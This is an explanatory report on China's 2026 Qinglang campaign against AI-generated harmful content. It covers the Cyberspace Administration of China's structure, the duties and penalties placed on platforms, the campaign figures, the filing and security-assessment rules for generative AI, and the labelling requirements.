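# China's 2026 campaign against harmful AI-generated content

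## What China announced in September 2026, and the rules behind it

On 2 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced the results of the second phase of a national campaign against the misuse of artificial intelligence. The authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of illegal or rule-breaking content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The campaign, which began at the end of April, mainly targeted fabricated information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors.

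The CAC sets the targets, provincial offices press the companies in their territory, and the companies delete the posts and close the accounts.

### The regulator and its local offices

The CAC belongs to both the Communist Party and the state. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 inside the propaganda system to clean up the internet and manage online news. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a new Party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping, and the State Council gave the merged office authority over online content. The Party upgraded the group to a commission in 2018. The merged office is called the Cyberspace Administration of China in its state role and the office of the Central Cyberspace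 Affairs Commission inside the Party.

Day to day, the agency looks much like other regulators. It writes rules, issues licences and imposes fines, but DigiChina found it much less open. As of 2022, it published no budget, organisation chart or annual report on information disclosure. Its director at the time was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

Provinces and cities have their own cyberspace offices. *Information control 2.0* (Alsabah, 2016) described a system with 31 offices at provincial level. The CAC directs them through notices. A typical one, the *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2022), is addressed to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees. Each office is responsible for the companies in its territory, and because the large platforms cluster in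 a few places, the offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong handle much of the work.

Local offices have some freedom in how they carry out the campaign. The Chinese text of the September announcement, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes four approaches. Beijing's office had platforms upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material. Shanghai's pushed companies to audit themselves and put out a public guide to the risks of AI apps. Zhejiang's gave large local platforms individual compliance advice, and Guangdong's called the main sites to a meeting and then pursued violations app by app. During the 2025 campaign on AI misuse, Shanghai's office alone had Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the e-commerce group PDD remove offending products and posts. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports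 that more than 820,000 posts were removed in under two months.

### Why platforms police their users

Chinese regulation requires companies that host users' posts to check them. Officials call this the platform's "primary responsibility". *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on disinformation, dates the duty to a State Council regulation of 2000, which required internet services to monitor for illegal content and stop distributing it when they found it. The authorities put more emphasis on this duty from about 2014, as private platforms became the main way people got news. Every relevant regulation since 2017 has included it.

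Chinese platforms must monitor posts in real time, verify the identity of everyone who posts, and link prominently to a reporting site that the CAC runs. American and European platforms have no general duty to look for illegal material. American platforms have broad immunity for what their users post, and European platforms keep their immunity if they remove illegal material once they actually know of it.

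Some scholars classify this as strict liability, but the Cambridge chapter argues that the label fits only the platform's relation to the government. If a user complains that a post infringes their rights, the platform avoids liability for damages by acting on the complaint promptly, much as in Europe. The platform's duty to the regulator is more severe, which the chapter attributes to the overriding purpose of Chinese content rules, managing public opinion. Convenience is probably another reason, since a few dozen companies are easier to supervise than hundreds of millions of users.

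### What a special campaign is

Qinglang, meaning "clear and bright", is a yearly series of enforcement drives by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Each special campaign has a theme, a list of targets and an end date, and it runs on top of routine supervision. One campaign in late 2025 concerned tipping on livestreams. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, recorded action against more than 73,000 livestream rooms in the campaign's first month. *Clear and Bright* (2026), a CAC notice for another campaign, gave provincial offices two months to deal with malicious hype about businesses. AI misuse has now had two campaigns. The first ran for three months in two phases (China Daily, 2025), and the 2026 campaign also has two phases but lasts four months.

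The 2022 notice on algorithms lays out the usual sequence. Companies first inspect themselves against the existing rules. Joint teams of central and local officials then visit some of them, and local offices may pick others to inspect. The inspectors report any gaps to the company and set a deadline for fixing them. They punish violations under the rules on recommendation algorithms, which came into force the month before the notice.

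Nothing in that sequence creates a new offence. The CAC normally publishes a binding rule in draft and takes comments for 30 days, whereas notices from administrative agencies are not legally enforceable in themselves, as DigiChina points out. A campaign notice changes what officials look for and how soon they expect results. That may matter more to a platform than the notice's legal status, because the office that forwards the notice also supervises the company for the rest of the year.

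A campaign also differs from a court case in that no judge establishes the facts and the people affected get no public hearing before a post disappears. In September the CAC published batches of example accounts with their names partly masked and a line or two on what each batch had done. Challenging such a decision afterwards is difficult. The CAC's own procedural rules provide for administrative appeals and lawsuits, but DigiChina found no lawsuits against the central body. A court in Harbin ruled in 2019 that the local cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that a citizen could sue. A year later the Shanghai office appears to have accepted being a defendant, so it was unsettled whether citizens could sue local offices.

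### Illegal content and harmful content

The campaign's targets fall into two legal classes, which the Cyberspace Administration of China defined in its *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020.

Article 6 of the 2020 Provisions lists the illegal content that nobody may produce, copy or publish, in ten specific categories and a catch-all. Many of the categories are political, such as subverting state power or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs. Two are directly relevant to AI cases. One covers rumours that disturb economic or social order, and the other covers insults, slander and other infringements of a person's reputation or privacy.

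The rules do not ban harmful content outright, but producers and platforms must "prevent and resist" it. Article 7 covers, for example, bloody or horrifying material that causes physical or mental discomfort, and material that could lead minors to imitate unsafe acts. It also ends with a catch-all for anything else that adversely affects the online environment, which gives officials wide discretion.

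Illegal and harmful content are hard to tell apart in places. Obscenity is illegal, while sexual suggestion is classed as harmful, and spreading violence and terror is illegal, while cruelty that upsets the viewer is classed as harmful. Using AI does not by itself change a post's class, because Article 23 only prohibits using technologies such as deep learning for activities that are already illegal. A synthetic video of an earthquake that never happened can therefore be illegal as a rumour, whereas a crude AI remake of a classic novel deceives nobody about current events and fits more easily under vulgar or tasteless content. Much of what the CAC set out to clear in the second phase, including the low-grade output it calls "digital swill", looks closer to the remake than to the earthquake video.

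Platforms may not carry illegal content at all, and they must keep harmful content off home pages, trending lists, recommendations and sections for children. Under Article 10, platforms that discover either kind must also take "disposal measures" at once, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The article does not specify deletion, but companies have a strong reason to delete during a campaign, since a regulator is far more likely to complain about leaving a post up than about removing one.

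AI content can also break the rules without being illegal or harmful. For example, a pleasant and accurate synthetic video breaks them if it lacks the required label.

### The rules the campaign enforces

The CAC launched the campaign by notice on 30 April 2026. The notice, as translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, cites two sets of rules by title, the 2023 measures on generative AI and the 2025 measures on labelling. Other rules supply the rest of the legal basis. The dates below for the AI-specific rules come from *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

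- 2017: the Cybersecurity Law, with fines for operators that fail to stop illegal content (amended from January 2026).
- March 2020: the 2020 Provisions, with the two classes of content and the platforms' duties.
- March 2022: the provisions on recommendation algorithms, with filing and security assessment for those that can sway opinion.
- January 2023: the provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover face swaps, cloned voices and other synthetic media.
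- August 2023: the interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public.
- September 2025: the labelling measures, which require a visible label and an embedded one.
- July 2026: the interim measures on humanlike chat services, which took effect while the campaign was under way.

### Penalties

Punishment for an ordinary account holder usually comes from the platform. Under Article 34 of the 2020 Provisions, the platform can warn the user, restrict the account's functions, suspend its updates or close it, based on the law or its own user agreement. The CAC used almost the same wording in September when it reported that platforms had dealt with the example accounts "in accordance with the law and the agreement". It did not say which penalty each account received.

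The regulator deals with companies directly, often starting with a summons at which officials tell executives what is wrong and set a deadline. It can then issue warnings, impose fines or order a company to suspend updates. In the September announcement, the CAC listed warnings, fines, removal and closure for apps and sites whose operators refused to make corrections. Prosecution is possible but rare. In the best-known case, the chief executive of the video platform Kuaibo was sentenced in 2016 to three and a half years in prison because the service hosted pornography on a huge scale.

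Fines for content violations used to be small. Under the old rules, the maximum was 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to the Cambridge chapter. Regulators made up for this by issuing fines repeatedly. Between January and November 2021, they fined the microblogging platform Weibo 44 times, a total of 14.3 million yuan, or roughly 325,000 yuan per fine.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised that ceiling twentyfold. Its Article 69 applies to operators that fail to stop, delete, record and report illegal content. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) sets out the tiers:

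| Circumstances | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for the individuals directly responsible (yuan) | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic violation | 50,000 to 500,000 | none listed | order to correct, warning, public notice |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 | possible suspension, closure or loss of licence |
| Particularly serious impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million | suspension, closure or loss of licence |

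The 10-million-yuan figure also appears in a separate article of the same law, and the two fines are easy to confuse. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a note by its law library, describes the other fine as applying to operators of critical infrastructure whose security failures have especially grave consequences, such as the loss of a system's main functions. The law gives no such example for the top tier of content fines and doesn't define a "particularly serious" impact, so the regulator has wide discretion over when to apply that tier.

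The higher fines apply most clearly to illegal content. CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*, a compliance guide, describes the offence as failing to stop information whose release a law or administrative regulation prohibits, and content that is merely harmful does not obviously fit that description. The amendments also added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, computing power, ethical norms and risk monitoring but gives platforms no new duty to remove anything. Under the amendments, the authorities can also waive the penalty for a minor violation if it does no harm and the company corrects it promptly, which rewards the quick self-correction that a campaign requires.

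Even 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, is modest for a large platform. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. Chinese platforms still seldom appeal against the regulator's decisions. The Cambridge chapter attributes this to the imbalance of power between them, because the government can revoke a platform's licence in an extreme case.

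## How the campaign ran and what its figures count

The CAC announced the 2026 campaign on 30 April, reported on phase one on 6 July and reported on phase two on 2 September. It had planned for the campaign to last four months, so the September report came out within days of the scheduled end.

Phase one covered AI services, and phase two covered what people made and posted with them. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), a summary by a regulatory news service, describes phase one as an attempt to improve governance at the source. If a chatbot refuses to produce banned material, or labels its output, platforms have less to remove later.

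### The fourteen targets

The CAC set seven targets for each phase. The table summarizes them in the notice's order, based on GMT8 Press's translation. Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| | Phase one: AI services | Phase two: content and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models without the required filing | Altered classics and "digital swill" |
| 2 | Weak safety review and filtering | False information |
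| 3 | Unsafe or unauthorised training data | Impersonation |
| 4 | Data poisoning | Violent, vulgar and sexual content |
| 5 | Missing or faulty labels | Content that harms minors |
| 6 | Hacking, unauthorised cloning and other illegal uses | Water armies |
| 7 | Poor oversight of open-source models | Rule-breaking AI products and apps |

The split between services and content is not strict. Phase one covered offering to clone voices without permission, while phase two covered posting a celebrity's cloned voice. The last items on phase two's list were also services, including counterfeit AI apps and tools that undress people in photographs.

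The seven sets of examples the CAC published in September match the seven phase-two targets, in the same order. The first six sets name 23 accounts on six platforms, by a count of the list Xinhua carried. Accounts on WeChat and on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, appear in all six sets. Kuaishou accounts appear in five, Xiaohongshu accounts in three, Weibo accounts in two and Bilibili accounts in one. The last set names four sites or apps that hosted sexual chat characters.

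Those 23 accounts are about one in 2,100 of those the authorities acted against in phase two. The CAC chose them as warnings to others, so they are a poor guide to which platform had the most violations, and perhaps also to what the platforms removed. In April the CAC's description of false information began with rumours about politics and public policy, and it included fake government announcements. But the September examples under that heading concern invented disasters, unspecified social news, superstition and misleading sales pitches. Officials probably prefer to publicise cases that few readers would defend.

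### From the notice to the platforms

Under the April notice, companies checked themselves while their local cyberspace office supervised, as is usual. The CAC also opened a special section for public complaints about AI, which gave officials a way to find violations that the companies had missed or not acted on.

Each office turned this into its own procedure. For phase one, the July report carried by Xinhua has five examples:

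- Beijing's office combined the platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and the checking of tips. It took down a batch of apps and the accounts that ran them.
- Shanghai's office wrote separate requirements for different types of platform and had companies improve their complaint channels.
- Zhejiang's office examined how well models screened their output, how safe their training data was and how they coped with data poisoning.
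- Guangdong's office used technical patrols, human review, site visits and summonses.
- Jiangsu's office, which the September report does not mention, opened a complaints window for five types of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels.

Zhejiang's office also had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat the same set of checks after every change to the software. For a chatbot, the checks might be a few thousand prompts that it should refuse, and the test would show whether an unrelated change has made it answer prompts it used to refuse. Repeated tests suit the campaign better than a single inspection because companies update their models often, and a model that passed before an update may fail after it.

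### How platforms find the content

The simplest method is keyword matching. Software compares titles, captions and comments with a list of banned terms and blocks the matches. It is fast and needs little computing power, but users can get round it with misspellings, homophones or text inside an image.

Fingerprint-matching software computes a short code from an image or video and compares it with the codes of known violations. Near-identical files give near-identical codes, so a platform can catch a copy even after someone has compressed or slightly cropped it. According to the July report in Xinhua, Alibaba improved both its fingerprint matching and its keyword blocking during phase one.

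Generative AI makes fingerprint matching less effective. Running the same prompt twice produces two files with different fingerprints, so matching catches reposts but misses new versions. This is presumably why Beijing's office pressed platforms in phase two to get better at recognising new variants.

The ten platforms named in the September report also enlarged their libraries of faces, voiceprints and past violations. A face library holds measurements of known faces, which software compares with each face in an upload. A voiceprint library does the same for voices. A match shows who appears in a clip but not whether the clip is fake, since genuine footage of an actor also matches. To establish that a clip is synthetic, the platform needs other evidence, such as an embedded label or the output of a detection model. Past violations serve as examples for comparison, and engineers can use them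 to train the next version of a model.

The platforms also improved their multimodal models, which process text, images and sound together. This matters because each part of a post may be harmless alone. For example, a picture of a flooded street breaks no rule, but adding a city's name and today's date can turn it into a false report of a disaster.

Such a model normally gives each post a score, and the platform decides which score is high enough to act on. A made-up example shows why that choice is hard. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 break the rules, and its model detects 95 percent of the violations but wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The model flags 9,500 violations and 99,900 lawful posts, so about 91 percent of its flags are mistakes. The platform can hire people to check the flags, or it can raise the threshold and miss more violations.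 During a campaign, it has a reason to remove everything the model flags instead.

It is unclear how much of the checking is done by people. Guangdong's office listed human review among its methods in July. The September account of the platforms' work, as Xinhua published it, covers models, libraries, a real-time system for policing faces and better complaint channels, but does not mention human reviewers. Large platforms employ many moderators, so the omission may only reflect what the CAC wanted to advertise.

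After detection, platforms impose a penalty and publish notices of some decisions. They published 46 notices in phase two, so most of the 49,000 accounts must have been reported publicly only as part of a total, if at all.

### Chatbots and app stores

Chatbots need different controls because much of their output never becomes a public post. Companies can screen the training data, the user's requests and the answers. In phase one, DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies during data collection and preparation, to keep out deliberately planted samples. MiniMax blocked attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software.

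Zhipu, another Chinese developer, built a multimodal review model and added cross-checks for conversations in which the user's intention changes. A user might begin with questions about a novel and, ten messages later, ask for something the model should refuse, with each message looking innocent by itself. In phase two the CAC also credited the makers of four popular chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, with stricter checks on source material, tighter limits on output and better labelling.

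App stores can stop a service before it reaches users. Google's store does not operate in mainland China, so Android users there get most apps from stores run by phone makers. During phase one, Huawei added a special review of generative AI apps, covering their filing and labels. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had set strict entry rules for developers and were retesting samples of the apps already listed. Retesting can catch developers who submit a harmless version for approval and change what the app does later. App stores cannot block services that run in a web browser, so local offices have to pursue those directly.

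### Which agencies took part

The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes a wider operation in which the CAC coordinates with the Ministry of Public Security (China's police ministry) and other agencies.

The official texts offer little support for this. In the translated April notice, the CAC gives instructions only to local cyberspace offices. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), an English summary from the day of the launch, also attributes the campaign to the CAC. The July report mentions other agencies once, when it describes a mechanism in Guangdong for coordinating several local departments, which it does not name. The September report mentions no agency outside the cyberspace system.

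The police may still have handled individual cases, since phase one covered network attacks and the theft of account keys, which are matters for criminal investigators. But neither results report lists any arrests or prosecutions, which Chinese authorities normally publicise when the police run a joint operation. On this evidence, the CAC ran the campaign, perhaps with police help in places.

### What the totals cover

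By 6 July, the authorities had dealt with over 14,000 AI products, removed more than 6 million items and acted against over 26,000 accounts. They had also taken down more than 1,300 AI-related product listings and nine open datasets. The September report covers only AI products, removed items and accounts. The table shows both phases alongside phase one of the 2025 campaign, whose official results Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*.

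| | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | 2026, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| AI products, or sites and apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| Items per account | about 259 | about 231 | about 114 |

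The September report's figures for items and products cannot be counts from the start of the campaign in April, although the report presents its totals as cumulative "so far". A running total of items could not have fallen from 6 million to 5.61 million. The account figure would fit either reading, since 49,000 is more than 26,000, but it probably covers the same period as the other two because the CAC gave all three in one sentence.

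The phases total more than 11.6 million items and about 75,000 actions against accounts. The number of separate accounts may be lower, since a platform could have suspended an account in May and closed it in August. The public heard mostly about 5.61 million items in September, slightly less than half of the campaign's total.

The pace hardly changed between phases, from roughly 90,000 items a day in phase one to 97,000 in phase two. These averages are based on the 67 days from the notice to the July report and the 58 days from then to the September report. They are approximate because the CAC may have closed its counts before the reports came out.

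The number of products fell by more than 80 percent between the phases, probably mostly because the targets changed. The categories also differ. The July figure covers websites, apps, AI agents and other products, while the September figure covers "websites, apps and so on", with no mention of agents. In the CAC's usage, an agent can be a chat character that a user set up in a few minutes, so including agents can quickly inflate a count.

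Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results of Clear and Bright*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, says that the 3,500 products of 2025 included agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. TechNode reported that Shanghai's office alone had counted about 2,700 agents eight days earlier. If the two counts used the same definitions, agents made up most of the national total. The 14,000 products of 2026 could also be mainly chat characters on a modest number of platforms, so the total should not be read as a number of companies.

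### Items per account

The authorities removed about 231 items for every account they acted against in phase one of the 2026 campaign, and about 114 in phase two. The drop alone does not show that offenders had become less prolific, or that officials had moved from large content farms to ordinary users.

The ratio cannot support either conclusion, because the items need not come from those accounts. A platform can delete a post without penalising its author, and probably does so for most first offences. It can also close an account that has posted very little. The CAC does not define an item, which might be a video, a comment, an image or one of many copies of the same clip. "Acted against" is just as broad, covering anything from a warning to permanent closure.

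The ratio of items to accounts may have halved simply because officials asked for more penalties. In the July report, the CAC promised tougher action against accounts and organisations in phase two. The number of accounts then nearly doubled, while the number of items stayed about the same.

Other official counts vary even more. In February 2026 the regulators announced action against accounts that had posted AI content without labels. TechNode (2026) gives totals of 13,421 accounts and more than 543,000 items, or about 40 items per account. Shanghai's figures from June 2025 work out to nearly 590 items per account. Users' behaviour alone can hardly explain a fourteenfold difference, so much of it must come from differences in what officials counted.

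### The comparison with 2025

Phase one is the fairest basis for comparing the two years because, according to China Daily, the 2025 plan also began with AI products and labelling and left impersonation, rumours and pornography for later. The phase one figures for 2026 were four times as high as those for 2025 for products, about six times as high for items and seven times as high for accounts. Phase one lasted perhaps ten days longer in 2026, which explains very little of the increase.

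Growth in AI content must be part of the reason, since video generators became much better and cheaper over that year. The labelling measures also took effect in September 2025, after that year's first phase had ended, so in 2026 platforms could remove unlabelled videos that would not have broken any binding labelling rule a year earlier. The April 2026 notice also covered a broader set of targets, including data poisoning and the management of open-source models. The published totals do not separate these causes, so the sixfold rise in removals is not evidence that abuse rose by the same amount.

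Another problem is Shanghai's share of the national totals. By 12 June 2025 the city's office had penalised more than 1,400 accounts, in addition to its 820,000 removals. Eight days later the national totals were 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts. Taken at face value, these figures mean Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the items and 38 percent of the accounts.

One explanation is that each removal counts toward the place where the platform has its headquarters. If a user in Sichuan posts a fake video on Xiaohongshu, the removal goes into Shanghai's figures, because Shanghai's office supervises the company. Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD are all based in Shanghai, so its share of removals should therefore be far above its share of the population.

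But the location of company headquarters cannot explain Shanghai's 85 percent share of removals. The companies behind Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and Baidu are in Beijing, Tencent is in Guangdong and Alibaba is in Zhejiang. If the Shanghai and CAC counts were comparable, all platforms outside Shanghai, including these, would have removed about 140,000 items in eight weeks, or 17 percent of Shanghai's number. They would also have removed around 60 items per penalised account, against nearly 590 in Shanghai. The two offices more likely counted different things. Shanghai may have included product listings or deletions that the platforms would have made anyway, and the CAC may have left these out.

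The Shanghai figures are consistent with removals clustering around headquarters, but measuring the effect would require counts from Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang that use the same definitions.

### Enforcement outside the campaign

The campaign totals also leave out much of what the authorities did about AI content in 2026. The February action on unlabelled posts came more than two months before the launch. The incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives another count in its entry *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The entry dates from 2 May, two days after the campaign began, so nearly all of the 98,000 removals must have come earlier. They may include the 13,421 accounts from February.

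The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage and deserves some caution. If it is right, the authorities removed more accounts over missing labels before the campaign than they acted against in both of its phases. The campaign would then be a busy period within continuous enforcement, and 75,000 accounts would be well below the year's total.

Another campaign overlapped with phase two. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), also machine-written, describes a four-month campaign against disturbing animations, unsuitable AI characters and harmful recommendations. If it began around the entry's date of 21 July, it would have run until about November. Content that harms minors was also one of the seven targets of phase two. A platform that removed a violent cartoon in August could have reported it under either campaign or both, and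 the September report does not explain how the CAC treats such cases.

### What the CAC leaves out

The July and September reports contain totals and examples but almost no information that would let an outsider check them. The names in the examples are masked, which spares the owners some public shaming but also makes it hard for a journalist or researcher to find the posts and judge whether they were described fairly.

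The most important missing number is how much content the platforms checked. Without it, eleven million removals could be a large or a tiny share of the AI content on Chinese platforms, and nobody can work out how common violations were or whether they became rarer between April and September.

Neither report includes an error rate. If one removal in a hundred was a mistake, the platforms took down about 116,000 items that broke no rule, but the true share could be much lower or much higher. The number of appeals and how many succeeded would give a rough idea, but the CAC didn't publish either figure.

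The figures also don't cover repeat offences. A person who loses an account may open another or move to a different platform, and an operator with hundreds of accounts can lose a few and carry on. Platforms verify the identity of everyone who posts, so they could count how many people came back. That count would measure deterrence better than the number of closures does.

The CAC did not divide its totals by target, platform or penalty, so readers cannot tell whether the 5.61 million items were mainly false news, sexual images or crude remakes of *Journey to the West*, or how many of the 49,000 accounts the platforms closed. The April notice also threatened penalties for agencies that manage online creators, but the September report has no figure for those agencies.

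## Unregistered AI services and unlabelled content

Two of the phase-one targets, unregistered AI services and unlabelled content, apply regardless of what the content depicts. A company breaks the rules if it opens an unregistered chatbot to the public, even one that only recommends recipes, and an app breaks them if it exports a harmless cartoon without a label. Officials can check registration and labelling at the source, which is far easier than checking posts. China had 602 million users of generative AI in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), but only about 2,200 filed or registered services and apps six months later.

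### Who must file

The filing duty comes from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that they could influence what many people think or do. This broad phrase would normally cover a general chatbot or image generator open to anyone. As 解 and colleagues explain, companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt. A bank whose staff use a model to summarise contracts therefore has no filing duty, but it may have one if it opens the model to customers.

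The filing requirement works much like licensing, because a provider must pass a security assessment and complete the filing before launch.

A company whose app directly calls someone else's filed model, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), goes through a shorter process. It registers with the local cyberspace office instead of filing nationally. A tutoring company that adds a filed chatbot to its homework app would do this. If it retrained the model on its own data, it might need its own filing, because registration covers only direct use. Either way, the app must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page, so users and inspectors can check the number against the official list.

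By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) lists totals of 748 and 435 for ten months earlier. Registrations rose from an average of 37 a month between January and August 2026 to 112 a month in September and October. New filings rose less, from about 46 a month to 67.

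The jump came just after the campaign, so it may include apps that inspectors or app stores had caught without a number. It may also reflect ordinary growth in AI apps, or local offices clearing a backlog of applications. The registry does not give companies' reasons for applying.

The clearest published penalties for skipping the procedure date from the 2025 campaign. Shanghai's office penalised three AI apps that had launched without completing it. In Zhejiang, the local office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not had a security assessment, according to The Next Web, which did not name the apps or give the size of any fine. Three penalties are few for Shanghai, which had 82 registered large models and 87 registered applications at the time, according to TechNode.

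The CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 AI products in phase one had broken the filing rules, so it is harder to tell how many unfiled services the 2026 campaign caught.

### What the security assessment tests

The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, so companies are not formally bound by it. But Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial compliance site, says a service must meet the standard's thresholds to complete its filing.

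The standard replaced a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which is available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The 2024 document lists 31 safety risks, including inciting people to subvert state power, ethnic and gender discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, inaccurate answers. The table shows the main tests. The pass mark for human checks and the entire last row come from the 2024 document, and the other figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions' account of the current standard.

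| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | no more than 5% refused |

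The last test stops developers from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. Its question bank has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot refuse every question that mentions politics and has to give answers that the assessors accept.

Small samples make these tests fairly imprecise. A model can wrongly answer 15 of the 300 questions on the refusal test and still pass. A model that generally refuses only 93 percent of such questions falls short of the standard, but it would pass about one attempt in ten by luck. The 2024 document also let providers run the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm, so a company could repeat the test until it passed. Local offices can guard against this by testing models with their own questions.

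The pass mark for general questions also allows one in ten answers to be unacceptable, so providers need filters that run while people are using the service. The standard requires a library of banned keywords covering 17 of the 31 risks, which providers must update weekly.

CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid updates in the Chinese industry.

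### Training data and open datasets

Under the interim measures, developers must keep a ledger of where their training data came from, whether they obtained it lawfully and who owns the rights. The exact duties vary with the data's source. The final version of the 2025 standard added detail, including procedures for excluding personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission.

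The ledger matters because random sampling will almost always miss very rare items. Checkers who review 4,000 items will notice if 10 percent of a dataset is pornography, but if one item in a million is a stolen medical record, their sample has only about a 0.4 percent chance of containing one. To find such records, an inspector needs to know which websites or files the developer collected.

Netflix, Sony and Warner Bros. sent cease-and-desist letters to ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, in February 2026 after it released the video model Seedance 2.0, according to the monthly AI newsletter of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. Netflix and Sony demanded that ByteDance remove their works from its training data, and Warner Bros. demanded that it stop training on the studio's characters. When the CAC acted against three ByteDance services two months later, it publicly cited missing labels but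 not training data.

Open datasets are harder to control because anyone can download them. Xinhua's July report does not include the names of the nine datasets removed in phase one or the reasons for their removal. They may have contained pirated books, personal information or samples planted to corrupt a model's answers. Nine is a small number, but a single popular dataset can be used to train dozens of models.

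Removing a dataset also doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded or models already trained on them. A good ledger would at least let a company check whether it had used a dataset that officials later condemned. The company could then decide whether to retrain the model, filter its answers or do nothing. Retraining and filtering could both be expensive.

### Visible and embedded labels

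The CAC released the labelling measures on 14 March 2025 together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025 (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Earlier rules required labels for particular techniques such as face swaps, but the new measures cover all AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes (OCPL, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*). In a translated article, the head of the CAC's technology bureau presented labelling as a response to synthetic media that people can no longer easily recognise (Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*).

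The visible label is for the audience. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a full translation of the standard, sets out its form for each medium:

- A text label must contain the term for AI together with "generated" or "synthesised".
- On an image, the lettering must be at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side, so at least 54 pixels on a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high.
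- A video needs lettering of the same relative size in its opening frames, for at least two seconds.
- Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The embedded label is for platforms and investigators. The service writes it into the file's metadata, which is data about the file stored along with its contents. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* names the fields used for images. "Label" records whether the file is AI-generated. "ContentProducer" identifies the service that made it, and "ProduceID" is the number that service assigned to it. "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID" record the same details for the platform that published it. Two reserved fields can hold security information, such as a code that shows whether someone has altered the file.

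For images, the guide uses XMP, a metadata format that common photo software can already read and that works with JPEG, PNG, GIF and several other file types. This makes the label easy to add and read, but it is also easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and text copied from a chatbot into a post has no file metadata.

A digital watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound itself, designed to survive some cropping and compression, so it is harder to lose than metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but require only metadata, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Measures*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. This suits small developers, who can write a few metadata fields without building a watermarking system, but it also means that the mandatory part of the embedded label is the easiest for users to remove.

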